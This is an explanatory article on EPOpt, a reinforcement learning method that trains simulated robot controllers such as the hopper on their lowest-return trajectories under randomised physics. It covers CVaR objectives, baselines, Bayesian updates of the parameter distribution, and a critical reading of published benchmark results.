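# EPOpt: training control policies on their worst trajectories, and what it costs in samples

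## Background: learning a control policy in a simulator whose physics varies

EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement learning method for training a robot's controller in simulation so that it keeps working when the real physics differs from the simulated physics. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error against a numerical score. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) proposed drawing new random values for quantities such as body mass and ground friction in each simulated run, then learning only from the runs with the lowest scores.

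### States, torques and returns

A common test problem is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation describes a torso, thigh, leg and foot connected by three hinges. At every time step, the controller receives the *state*, eleven numbers that give the torso's height and tilt, the three joint angles, and six velocities. It outputs an *action*, which consists of three torques (turning forces), one per hinge. Each torque can take any value between −1 and 1 newton metre, so there is no finite list of actions to try.

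The simulator then advances by 0.008 seconds and produces a *reward*. In the version Rajeswaran and colleagues used, the reward is the forward speed, plus 1 for staying upright, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode ends when the hopper falls or after 1,000 steps.

A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Here, each policy is a neural network that outputs the centre of a bell curve for each torque, and the torque applied is a random draw from that curve. The robot needs this randomness to try new actions. The record of states, actions and rewards in one episode is a *trajectory*, written τ, and its *return* R(τ) is the sum of its rewards, sometimes with later rewards given less weight. A hopper that stood still for a whole episode would collect a return of about 1,000 from the upright bonus alone. According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, a return above 2,500 roughly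 corresponds to hopping forward for the full episode without falling.

### One policy gradient step

No one labels the correct torque for each state, so learning has to work backwards from the returns. A *policy gradient* method does this in batches. It runs the current policy for N episodes, compares each return with a reference level called the *baseline*, and adjusts the network's weights θ so that the actions in better-than-expected trajectories become more likely and the actions in worse-than-expected ones less likely. In its simplest form, a variant of the derivation that Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, sets out, the step is

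$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(R(\tau_i)-b\bigr)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\hat g .$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability density of choosing torques a in state s, and moving the weights along the gradient of its logarithm makes those torques more likely. The baseline is b and the step size is η. If b is 2,700, an episode that returned 3,500 enters the sum with weight +800, so the step makes its torques more likely. An episode that ended in an early fall and returned 400 enters with weight −2,300, so the step makes its torques less likely.

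A good baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. Hopper returns are mostly positive, so without a baseline the sum would push up the probability of nearly every action in the batch, including the ones that led to a fall, and only the differences in the size of the pushes would carry information. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the average of the gradient estimate unchanged. Action probabilities always sum to one, so a uniform push on all actions, weighted by how often each occurs, cancels out. In practice the baseline is often a second network that predicts the return from the current state, and most implementations also credit each action only with the rewards that came after it.

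The formula contains the policy's probabilities but no derivative of the physics, so the simulator can be a black box whose settings change from one episode to the next. A batch describes the policy that generated it, so the method discards the batch after one or a few updates and simulates a new one.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) looks for the step with the greatest estimated improvement that keeps the new action probabilities within a fixed average distance of the old ones. It limits the change because a batch gives unreliable estimates for a policy very different from the one that produced it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) discourages large changes with less computation. It clips the objective so that there is no further gain from moving a sampled action's probability past a set ratio to its old value. Lee describes PPO as often a practical default where simulators can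 produce fresh episodes in bulk.

### Environment parameters and the gap between simulator and robot

A simulator needs values for quantities such as the torso's mass, the friction of the ground and the damping in the joints. These *environment parameters* stay fixed for a whole episode, and a programmer can set them in the simulator, but the policy cannot observe them. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) call them environment variables in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* and give the example of wind, which an engineer training a helicopter controller can set in a simulator but not outdoors.

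The values in the simulator are never quite right. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many reasons. Some parameters are hard to measure or drift with wear. Simulators treat bodies as rigid and reduce contact to a few points, while real materials deform and friction changes with speed. Battery voltage drops under load, so motors deliver less torque than the model assumes. The paper separates this *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and on the real robot. A policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap if its behaviour does not depend on the details the simulator gets wrong.

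There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce that kind of policy. It reinforces any behaviour that raises the simulated return, including behaviour that works only at one exact mass. Rajeswaran and colleagues used TRPO to train hopper policies, each at a single torso mass, and then tested them at other masses. Even a slight difference in mass made the hopper fall over as it tried to move forward.

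The simplest remedy is *domain randomisation*. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws the environment parameters at random from a chosen range, and the policy trains on every resulting trajectory. The update rule stays the same. Because the policy isn't given the parameters, it must learn behaviour that works tolerably across the range. Aljalbout and colleagues count this among the most widely used methods for transferring policies from simulation to real robots, with successes in dexterous manipulation, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing.

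Domain randomisation has limits. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned and simulated environments, points out that it varies the numbers inside a fixed physics engine whose structure may itself be wrong. For example, no choice of friction coefficient turns a rigid foot into a soft one. A policy that must cope with widely different bodies may also move cautiously on all of them, so Lee advises measuring what one can and randomising over the uncertainty that remains. Finally, domain randomisation usually maximises the *average* return over the range, which can be high even when the policy fails badly on some of the bodies in it.

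### Average, quantile and CVaR on one batch

An objective that counts only the average return is *risk-neutral*. A *risk-averse* objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, motivates such objectives by noting that policies that do well on average can be highly unreliable in practice. Two measures recur throughout this literature, and the invented returns below illustrate both. Policy A hops fast, policy B hops more carefully, and each runs once on the same ten bodies.

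| Torso mass | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 900 | 2,000 |
| 4.6 | 2,900 | 2,400 |
| 5.1 | 3,100 | 2,500 |
| 5.5 | 3,300 | 2,600 |
| 5.9 | 3,500 | 2,700 |
| 6.2 | 3,400 | 2,700 |
| 6.6 | 3,300 | 2,600 |
| 7.0 | 3,200 | 2,400 |
| 7.7 | 3,000 | 2,300 |
| 8.8 | 400 | 300 |

The *tail fraction* ε, which papers on risk usually call α, is the share of outcomes that counts as bad. In this example, ε is 0.2. The *ε-quantile*, also called value at risk or VaR, is the return that marks off the worst fraction ε of outcomes. Formally, it is the smallest value z for which the probability of a return of z or less is at least ε. Two of A's ten returns are 900 or lower, so A's 0.2-quantile is 900.

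*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return within the worst fraction. For a continuous distribution of returns, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R \mid R\le \mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(R)\bigr].$$

*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) computes CVaR for a finite sample by sorting the outcomes and averaging the lowest ones. A's two lowest returns are 400 and 900, so its CVaR is 650.

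The quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. If A's return with the heaviest body had been −5,000 instead of 400, the quantile would still be 900, but the CVaR would drop from 650 to −2,050. Both measures come from finance, where they are applied to losses, so higher values are worse. A bank's CVaR at the 95% level is the average of its worst 5% of losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, preferred CVaR partly because the VaR of two combined portfolios can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, and partly because VaR is hard to optimise, as a search can get stuck in one of its many local optima. They showed how to minimise CVaR directly.

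The two policies now compare as follows.

| Measure | A | B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 2,700 | 2,250 | A |
| CVaR at ε = 0.2 | 650 | 1,150 | B |
| Single worst return | 400 | 300 | A |

A has the higher average because it is faster on the eight middling bodies, but B has the higher CVaR because it stays upright on the light body, where A falls. A also wins on the strict worst case, since both policies fall on the heaviest body and A collects 100 more before it does. A strict worst-case objective would base the choice on that one episode. Rajeswaran and colleagues accordingly present CVaR as a softened version of the worst-case objective in robust control, with ε setting how far to soften it. At ε = 1, CVaR is the plain average, and as ε shrinks it approaches the worst case. The choice of ε can change which policy ranks higher. In this batch, A is ahead again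 at ε = 0.4, by 1,800 to 1,750.

### Rare large penalties

One kind of bad outcome is a robot falling when it is simulated with certain bodies. A harder kind is the *rare large penalty*, an unlikely event that lowers the return enough to change which policy is best. Paul and colleagues use the broader term "significant rare event", which also covers rare large bonuses. Their standard example is a mobile robot that misjudges its position. Such errors may be uncommon, but they can lead to collisions so damaging that expected performance depends mostly on how well the robot copes with these errors.

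Some invented numbers show how an average can hide this. Let fast driving return 3,000 in 99 episodes out of 100 and −200,000 in the remaining one, when a position error leads to a crash. Slow driving always returns 2,500. The true average for fast driving is 970, so slow driving is much the better policy even for someone who cares only about averages. But a batch of ten fast episodes contains no crash about nine times in ten, and its average is then 3,000. If one crash does turn up, the batch average is −17,300. No batch of ten gives a figure anywhere near 970. Training on such batches means long stretches in which the gradient favours speed, broken by occasional violent corrections, and Paul and colleagues warn that it can settle on a highly suboptimal policy. (Rarity alone does not do this. Had the crash episode returned −2,000, fast driving would average 2,950 and remain the best choice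 on that measure.)

Replacing the average with CVaR, which averages only the worst fraction of trajectories, gives more weight to any crash in the batch. But if the simulator has drawn no crash, a CVaR estimated from that batch is as misleading as the average.

EPOpt implements the CVaR objective by filtering each batch. With ε = 0.2, it would update policy A only on the episodes from the lightest and heaviest of the ten bodies and discard the other eight, although the computer has already simulated them. A fell in both of the episodes EPOpt keeps, which is a reason to concentrate on them, but the eight it discards are the only ones that show successful hopping.

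## The EPOpt algorithm, step by step

### The objective

EPOpt starts with a probability distribution over the environment parameters, which expresses the designer's belief about what the real robot might be like. For the hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues used four normal distributions, each cut off at both ends.

| Parameter | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
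| Ground friction | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Joint damping | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| Joint inertia | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Write p for one draw of all four numbers, and η(θ, p) for the *expected return* of a policy with weights θ in that environment, meaning the average over all the trajectories the policy could produce there. Domain randomisation maximises the average of η over every p. EPOpt aims to maximise the average over only those environments where η is lowest:

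$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\,\eta(\theta,p)\;\big|\;\eta(\theta,p)\le y_\varepsilon(\theta)\,\bigr],$$

where y is the ε-quantile of η across environments. This is the CVaR of the previous section, applied to the expected returns of environments. The cut-off depends on θ, so the set of hard environments changes during training. Once a policy has learned to handle light torsos, they leave the worst fraction and other bodies take their place. Nobody has to decide in advance which bodies are hard.

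The objective is the plain average again when ε = 1, and as ε approaches 0 it approaches the *max-min* objective of robust control, which picks the policy that performs best in its worst environment.

Max-min has two drawbacks that a moderate ε avoids. It depends on the range of the parameters but not on how likely each value is, so a torso mass of 3 matters as much as a mass of 6. Its objective can also depend entirely on a case that no policy can improve. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of medical treatments in which a fatal outcome is sometimes unavoidable. Maximising the minimum then gives no useful guidance, but the average over the worst tenth still rises when a policy does better on the other cases in that tenth.

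### An adversary with a limited budget

The same objective has an equivalent form as a contest. Suppose an adversary sees the policy and may then change how likely each environment is, in order to make the average return as low as possible. The adversary works under one limit: it may not multiply the probability of any environment by more than 1/ε. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, build on this form of CVaR, which for returns reads

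$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\xi(p)\,\eta(\theta,p)\bigr],\qquad 0\le\xi(p)\le\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon},\quad \mathbb{E}_p[\xi(p)]=1 .$$

Here ξ(p) is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of p, and the last condition keeps the total probability at one. The adversary does the most damage by applying the largest allowed factor to the worst environments until the total probability reaches one. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives the solution as a weight of 1/ε on every outcome below the ε-quantile and zero on all others.

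We can check this with policy A's ten returns from the previous section by treating them as the expected returns of ten equally likely bodies. With ε = 0.2, the adversary can raise a body's probability from 0.1 to at most 0.5. It puts 0.5 on the lightest body and 0.5 on the heaviest, which lowers the average return from 2,700 to 650, A's CVaR. At ε = 1, it can multiply each probability by at most one, so it can't change anything. Near ε = 0, there is effectively no limit, and it puts all the probability on the worst body.

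This form shows how CVaR protects against errors in the designer's bell curves, which are guesses. If the true distribution makes no environment more than 1/ε times as likely as the designer assumed, the policy's average return under the true distribution is at least its CVaR. With ε = 0.1, the bound holds even if the designer underestimates the share of light torsos tenfold. However, the bound applies only to an average over many robots. A single robot has a single mass, which puts all the probability on one point, and no finite limit on the ratio allows that. Its return can therefore fall below the CVaR, as the returns of some environments in the worst fraction normally do.

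### One iteration

Rajeswaran and colleagues turn the objective into a short loop. With their settings and ε = 0.1, one iteration runs as follows.

1. Draw 240 settings of the environment parameters from the distribution.
2. Run the current policy once in each of the 240 environments, for up to 1,000 time steps, and record the trajectory and its return.
3. Sort the 240 returns and find the ε-quantile, which here is the 24th lowest.
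4. Keep the 24 trajectories with returns at or below the quantile and discard the other 216.
5. Take one TRPO step on the 24, using a baseline fitted to the same 24.

Each iteration starts with 240 new environments. In the hopper experiments, training ran for 150 iterations (36,000 simulated trajectories) when only torso mass varied and 200 iterations (48,000 trajectories) when all four parameters varied.

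The filter in steps 3 and 4 is the only part specific to EPOpt. Step 5 can use any policy gradient method that learns from batches, which is why Rajeswaran and colleagues call EPOpt a meta-algorithm. They also tried REINFORCE, which takes the plain gradient step without TRPO's limit on how much the policy changes. With ε = 1 and the same type of baseline, TRPO performed significantly better than REINFORCE.

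EPOpt doesn't train an adversary, because filtering each batch already emphasizes the trajectories on which the policy does worst. Averaging over the worst tenth of a batch is the same as giving those trajectories a weight of ten and the rest a weight of zero. The algorithm draws from the same distribution at every iteration, whatever the policy's weaknesses, and hard environments gain influence only because the update excludes the easy ones. The paper's introduction is therefore not strictly accurate when it describes this as adversarial training in which models that give the policy trouble are "sampled more often".

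### Hard environments and unlucky trajectories

The objective ranks environments by expected return, but estimating an expected return takes many trajectories and EPOpt runs only one per environment, so it ranks single trajectories instead. The return of a single trajectory depends partly on chance, because the policy draws its torques at random and the starting position varies between episodes. A low return may therefore mean that the environment is hard, or that chance lowered the return in an ordinary one.

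An invented example shows how much the two rankings can differ. Half of all simulated hoppers have a medium torso and half have a heavy one. The medium hopper returns 3,300 in 90% of episodes, but in the other 10% it trips and returns 500. The heavy hopper always returns 2,000. The expected returns are 3,020 and 2,000, so at ε = 0.05 the worst environments all have heavy torsos, and the objective puts all the training there. But the episodes where the medium hopper trips make up exactly 5% of trajectories and have the lowest returns. In a large batch, the filter therefore keeps almost only these trajectories, and the heavy hopper has almost no influence on the updates.

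In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) studied the CVaR of the total return when the environment itself is uncertain. They proved that the adversary can then make both bad environments and bad luck within an environment more likely. Along any trajectory, the product of the factors by which it raises these two probabilities cannot exceed its budget of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, an adversary that makes light torsos five times as likely can make a given unlucky sequence of events on a light torso at most twice as likely. Chow and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for a single known environment, where the adversary has to spread its budget over the time steps and so cannot make the worst happen at every one.

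In EPOpt's stated objective, an adversary can change only the probabilities of environments. An adversary that can also change the probabilities of random outcomes within each environment does at least as much damage, so the CVaR over trajectories never exceeds the CVaR over environments at the same ε. In the invented example, the CVaR is 500 over trajectories and 2,000 over environments. The procedure is therefore stricter than the objective it is supposed to approximate.

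EPOpt ranks individual trajectories, which helps if a fall would break something. A policy that trips once in ten episodes on an ordinary body then needs correcting, and ranking environments by their averages would hide the problem. But if the aim is to cope with an unknown body, updates on trajectories that went badly by chance take the place of updates on hard bodies. Some of that chance comes from the random torques the policy uses for exploration, which an engineer can switch off after training.

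On the hopper, the gap was probably small by the end of training. When Rajeswaran and colleagues tested their final ε = 0.1 policy, the 10th percentile of its returns on each body was close to its expected return there. Returns on the same body varied only because of the starting conditions, so the test didn't measure the effect of random torques during training. It also provides little evidence about early training, when a poor policy may fall or stay up by chance, or about tasks with more randomness within each episode.

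Greenberg and colleagues describe a procedure that ranks environments, as the objective requires. It runs the policy M times in each environment, averages the M returns, picks the environments with the lowest averages, and keeps all M trajectories from each. It therefore keeps good trajectories from hard environments, which EPOpt would discard. With M = 10 in the example above, the medium hopper would average about 3,000 and almost never rank as harder than the heavy one.

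This requires more simulation, since ten runs in each of 240 environments make 2,400 trajectories per iteration. Keeping the total at 240 trajectories would leave only 24 environments, and the worst tenth of those is two or three. Greenberg and colleagues themselves set M to 1 in their experiments, although each run consisted of two to four episodes in the same environment, which averages out some of the luck.

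### The warm-up

EPOpt trains on every trajectory at first and starts filtering later. Rajeswaran and colleagues report, without showing learning curves, that a small ε in the first iterations made learning unstable. They attribute this to the filtered update mainly penalizing poor trajectories, which restricts the exploration an untrained policy needs to find good ones. To compare values of ε, they therefore ran the first 100 iterations at ε = 1, which keeps every trajectory, then switched to the chosen ε for another 100.

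The policy therefore trains with ordinary domain randomisation for the first half of its iterations, then only on its worst trajectories for the second half. At ε = 0.1, EPOpt simulates 24,000 trajectories in the second half and trains the policy on 2,400 of them. The ε = 1 policy in the same comparison also trained for 200 iterations of 240 trajectories, so any difference between the two comes from the filter and not from extra simulation.

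Tasks other than the hopper can also need a head start. In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) derived the CVaR policy gradient that EPOpt draws on. They tested it on the video game Tetris, starting from a policy that several iterations of ordinary policy gradient had already improved.

### The baseline

In ordinary policy gradients, a baseline reduces noise and leaves the average of the gradient estimate unchanged. After filtering, the baseline also affects which trajectories the update makes more likely. Policy A's two kept trajectories returned 400 and 900. Both ended in a fall, but both returns are positive, so a step without a baseline would make both falls more likely. In the full batch, the eight good trajectories would outweigh this effect, because their returns are larger and the probabilities have to sum to one, but the filter has removed them.

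Tamar and colleagues showed that the ordinary estimator, applied to the worst samples without a baseline, does not converge to the true gradient, however large the batch. In their example, the return follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the only adjustable weight is its mean m, and ε is 0.5. Raising the mean by one raises the CVaR by one, so the true gradient is always 1. The estimate without a baseline averages about 1 − 0.8m. Once m exceeds about 1.25, the estimate has the wrong sign and training would make the policy worse. (The paper prints the term in m with the opposite sign, but the calculation gives a minus.) Subtracting the ε-quantile from each return removes the error.

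For EPOpt, Rajeswaran and colleagues use a different baseline, which predicts the return with a linear function of features that change over the course of the episode. They fit it only to the kept trajectories. If they fitted it to all 240, it would predict a typical episode's return, and nearly all of the worst 24 would fall far short of that. Fitting it to only those 24 means each is compared with other bad trajectories.

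The EPOpt paper tests how much the baseline matters by training a hopper policy with a baseline for 100 iterations at ε = 1, then continuing for another 100 at ε = 0.1, once with the baseline and once without. Without it, the average return over the training distribution dropped very quickly. The same happened in runs that also had no baseline during the first 100 iterations. Leaving out the baseline also led to poor learning when ε stayed at 1, but there the cause is a noisy gradient rather than one that points in the wrong direction.

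These experiments compare EPOpt's baseline with no baseline, but not with the quantile, which can give quite different updates. For policy A the quantile is 900, so using it as the baseline gives the kept returns of 400 and 900 weights of −500 and 0. A baseline fitted to the two kept trajectories would start near their average of 650, giving weights of −250 and +250, and EPOpt would then reinforce the better of the two falls. Greenberg and colleagues therefore count EPOpt among the methods that accept a biased gradient to reduce noise. Rajeswaran and colleagues justify their choice by its good empirical results, but the ablation supports them only in showing that filtering fails without any baseline.

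The bias also comes from ranking trajectories. Greenberg and colleagues proved that when the filter instead ranks environments by their true expected returns, any baseline that does not depend on the policy's weights leaves the gradient unbiased. A change in the policy can make a low-return trajectory more or less probable, and so change which trajectories make up the worst fraction, but it cannot change how often the simulator draws an environment with a heavy torso.

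### Updating the distribution from target data

The steps so far take the distribution over environment parameters as given. If the designer's guess at that distribution is far off, training on the worst tenth of its trajectories may still not include anything like the real robot. The other half of Rajeswaran and colleagues' method corrects the guess with data from the *target*, the system the policy finally has to work on.

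Training then proceeds in rounds. EPOpt trains a robust policy on the current distribution, the policy runs for one episode on the target, and a Bayesian update shifts the distribution towards parameters that explain what happened. To compute the update, the method draws many candidate settings p₁, p₂, … from a sampling distribution and gives each a weight

$$w_i\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\text{prior}}(p_i)}{P_{\text{sampling}}(p_i)}\;\prod_{t}P\bigl(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,p_i\bigr).$$

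The product is the probability that a simulator with parameters pᵢ would produce the observed sequence of states, given the torques the policy applied. If the target's torso accelerates more slowly than a torso of mass 6 would, candidates near 6 get little weight and heavier ones get more. The fraction in front corrects for drawing the candidates from a distribution other than the prior. A new bell curve fitted to the weighted candidates becomes the training distribution for the next round. The calculation needs some randomness in the simulated physics, which also stands in for sensor error. With exact physics, the slightest mismatch would give every candidate a probability of zero.

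Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on a hopper whose torso mass and ground friction lay far outside the likely region of the initial distribution. They drew the candidates uniformly so that values with low prior probability were also tested. After five target episodes, the policy's return on the target passed 2,500, which roughly corresponds to a full episode without a fall. After ten rounds, the distribution matched the target accurately, and 11 episodes of target data were enough for a good policy. TRPO trained from scratch on the target would need more than 20,000 trajectories to perform as well.

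The comparison between 11 and 20,000 counts only episodes on the target, not the simulated trajectories that EPOpt uses to train its policy between those episodes. At 240 trajectories per iteration, EPOpt passes 20,000 simulated trajectories in its 84th iteration, and the hopper policies in the other experiments each took 150 or 200 iterations. For a physical robot, using more simulation to reduce real episodes can still be very worthwhile, because simulated falls cause no damage and simulations can run in parallel. But the target in this test was also a simulated hopper, and it differed from the training environments only in two parameters that the method could adjust.

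Rajeswaran and colleagues also note that the update needs more candidates as the number of unknown parameters grows, so it takes a lot of computation beyond a handful of parameters. They add that drawing candidates from the prior is fast and reliable only if the prior gives the true parameters a reasonable probability. Otherwise the designer needs a sampling distribution that covers the whole parameter space, as the uniform distribution did for two parameters.

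## How much robustness it buys when physical parameters vary

The first test of EPOpt varied only the hopper's torso mass. Rajeswaran and colleagues compared the brittle TRPO policies described earlier, each trained at a single mass (3, 6 or 9), with a policy that EPOpt trained at ε = 0.1 on masses ranging from 3 to 9. The EPOpt policy succeeded at nearly every mass tested, with almost no loss of performance at any.

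The EPOpt policy in this comparison trained on many bodies and also concentrated on the trajectories where it did worst, so the comparison can't show what the filter contributes. A second test separates the two effects. The simulator varied torso mass, friction, damping and inertia together, over the ranges given in the previous section. One policy trained with TRPO at the mean values only, one with EPOpt at ε = 1, which amounts to domain randomisation, and one with EPOpt at ε = 0.1. The test covered combinations of torso mass and ground friction, the two parameters that affected the hopper most. The ε = 0.1 policy hopped well over the widest range of combinations.

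The same paper repeats the experiment on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors. Torso mass again ranged from 3 to 9. Friction ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, joint damping from 0.5 to 2.5 and joint inertia from 0.05 to 0.2. The EPOpt policy ran well on all the bodies in the distribution. The paper gives numbers for the hopper but only a heat map for the half-cheetah, so it is hard to judge how much the filter contributed to the half-cheetah result.

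### Fewer falls for a slightly lower average

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained one hopper policy for each of eight values of ε and tested them all on a grid of physical parameters to see how ε matters. The table gives some of their results.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (mean parameters) | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
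| ε = 1 (no filter) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| ε = 0.4 | 3,126 | 1,013 | 1,241 | 3,114 | 3,412 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

All of the improvement in the mean comes from varying the physics, which raises it from 1,710 for the single-model policy to 3,224 at ε = 1, with no filtering. Filtering at ε = 0.1 lowers the mean by 5%, to 3,063, but more than doubles the 10th percentile, from 1,354 to 2,848.

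If 2,500 roughly marks a full episode without a fall, the percentiles also indicate how often each policy fell. The single-model policy fell in more than 50% of the test cases. Policies trained with ε at 1 or 0.5 fell in 25% to 50%, those at 0.4 and 0.2 in 10% to 25%, and those at 0.1 and 0.05 in 5% to 10%. On this reading, the filter worked as intended and cut the share of falls by more than half, though it led to somewhat slower hopping on the bodies that the unfiltered policy already handled.

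These shares are for the test grid, which gives unusual bodies more weight than the bell curves used in training. The policies would probably fall less often on bodies drawn from those curves.

The 5th percentile rises much less, from 1,198 at ε = 1 to 1,618 at ε = 0.1. Both figures are well below 2,500, so the worst twentieth of cases still ended in falls, perhaps a little later in the episode. Hopper returns cluster into falls and full episodes, with little in between, so a percentile jumps from one cluster to the other once the share of falls drops below it. This explains the large jump at the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile alone would make the filter look much less effective. The average over the worst tenth, which the filter is designed to raise, would give a fairer picture than either percentile, but the paper doesn't report it.

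Reducing ε further, from 0.1 to 0.05, did not help. It gained 44 points at the 5th percentile but lost 215 at the 10th and 174 in the mean. The results also show signs of noise, because the 5th percentile at ε = 0.5 is 214 points lower than with no filter, although a policy trained on its worst half of trajectories should do better there. Each row appears to describe a single trained policy, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs. The halving of falls is large enough to take seriously, but the 420-point gain at the 5th percentile is only about twice the unexplained drop at ε = 0.5.

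### A torso mass that training never varied

A designer can randomise only the parameters they think of. To simulate overlooking one, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 during training, varied friction, damping and inertia as before, and tested the resulting ε = 0.1 policy on other masses. It coped with a broad range of masses, though fewer than a policy trained on varied masses.

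This is encouraging, because a real robot will always differ from the simulator in ways nobody has listed. But the test compared EPOpt only with a policy trained on one fixed model with a mass of 6. It did not include a policy trained with varied physics but without the filter, so the robustness to mass may come entirely from domain randomisation. The overlooked parameter was also only a number in the simulator's equations, so the test does not show whether the policy can handle errors in the structure of those equations.

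### An independent test on six tasks

A policy's training return is a poor guide to its robustness. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) found in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* that picking algorithms by training return leads to the wrong choice when the physics later changes. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested EPOpt and several other algorithms inside and outside the range of physical parameters used for training.

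The experiments used six simulated tasks. In CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), MountainCar (driving up a hill) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum), the controller chooses from a short list of fixed actions, such as pushing left or right. In Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, it chooses forces on a continuous scale.

Each task had a fixed version with default physics, a random version that drew parameters from a range around the defaults, and an extreme version that drew them from bands just outside that range. The hopper's motor power, for example, was between 0.60 and 0.90 in the random version, and either 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 in the extreme version. Its torso density and friction followed the same pattern. The score was the percentage of episodes in which the policy reached a set goal, which for the hopper was travelling 20 metres. The researchers trained every policy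 for 15,000 episodes, tested it on 1,000, and averaged the results of five runs.

They combined EPOpt with two base algorithms, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic). A2C is a policy gradient method that normally updates after only a few time steps. With ordinary feed-forward networks, the average success rates over the six tasks were as follows:

| Algorithm | Fixed physics | Inside the training range | Outside the training range |
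|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.22 | 70.57 | 48.37 |
| EPOpt on PPO | 85.40 | 85.15 | 59.26 |
| A2C | 78.14 | 76.63 | 63.72 |
| EPOpt on A2C | 2.46 | 7.68 | 2.35 |

The paper's main finding is that plain algorithms generalise better than methods designed for the purpose. This finding covers every combination tested, not just the first two rows, where EPOpt improves PPO on every measure and gives the best result of all inside the range. EPOpt on A2C almost never learned anything. EPOpt on PPO also did badly with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. It succeeded in 15.40% of episodes inside the range, against 41.03% for plain PPO with the same networks. RL², a method that uses such a memory to adapt to the current physics, reached at most 46.32% in the main comparison and 65.19% in a side test with different settings, still short of plain A2C. Outside the range, plain A2C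 beat everything. The main finding is therefore mostly about reliability, since EPOpt helped in only one of the four combinations that Packer and colleagues tried and seriously hurt performance in the other three.

EPOpt's failure on A2C probably has little to do with filtering. It failed to learn the tasks even with fixed physics, succeeding in only 2.46% of episodes. Plain A2C updated after 5, 10 or 15 time steps, but EPOpt has to finish a batch of episodes before it can rank them. Here a batch was 100 episodes, so training contained only 150 batches, and A2C takes one gradient step per batch while PPO takes several. The filter was also off for the first 100 batches, when a policy should already have been learning something.

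### Where the gain on PPO came from

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages do not show. Each cell in the next table gives the success rate inside the training range, then the rate outside it.

| Task | PPO | EPOpt on PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100.00 / 86.20 | 99.46 / 73.58 | 100.00 / 93.63 |
| MountainCar | 84.12 / 90.21 | 84.86 / 87.42 | 84.10 / 89.72 |
| Acrobot | 72.78 / 64.93 | 69.20 / 65.05 | 72.88 / 66.56 |
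| Pendulum | 31.80 / 0.00 | 77.34 / 54.72 | 99.86 / 90.27 |
| HalfCheetah | 95.02 / 38.51 | 99.28 / 53.41 | 91.96 / 40.54 |
| Hopper | 39.68 / 10.36 | 80.78 / 21.39 | 11.00 / 1.63 |

Inside the range, Pendulum and Hopper together account for 99% of EPOpt's average gain over PPO. The Pendulum gain is weak evidence of robustness, because even with fixed physics PPO scored zero there and EPOpt scored 100. With fixed physics, the filter has no hard environments to pick out, so something else must have made the difference, most likely batch size. EPOpt's batch of 100 Pendulum episodes contains 20,000 time steps, while plain PPO collected at most 512 per iteration.

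Hopper is better evidence. PPO succeeded in 85.54% of episodes with fixed physics, so it could learn the task, but in only 39.68% when the physics varied. EPOpt reached 80.78%, which fits the original hopper results. Batch size could matter here too, because a full hopper episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a 512-step PPO trajectory covers only part of an episode with one body, whereas each EPOpt batch covered 100 bodies. Packer and colleagues did not run EPOpt with the same large batches and no filter, which would have settled the question. Their EPOpt policies also spent little time under the filter, which was active only for the last 5,000 episodes and kept a tenth of them, or 500.

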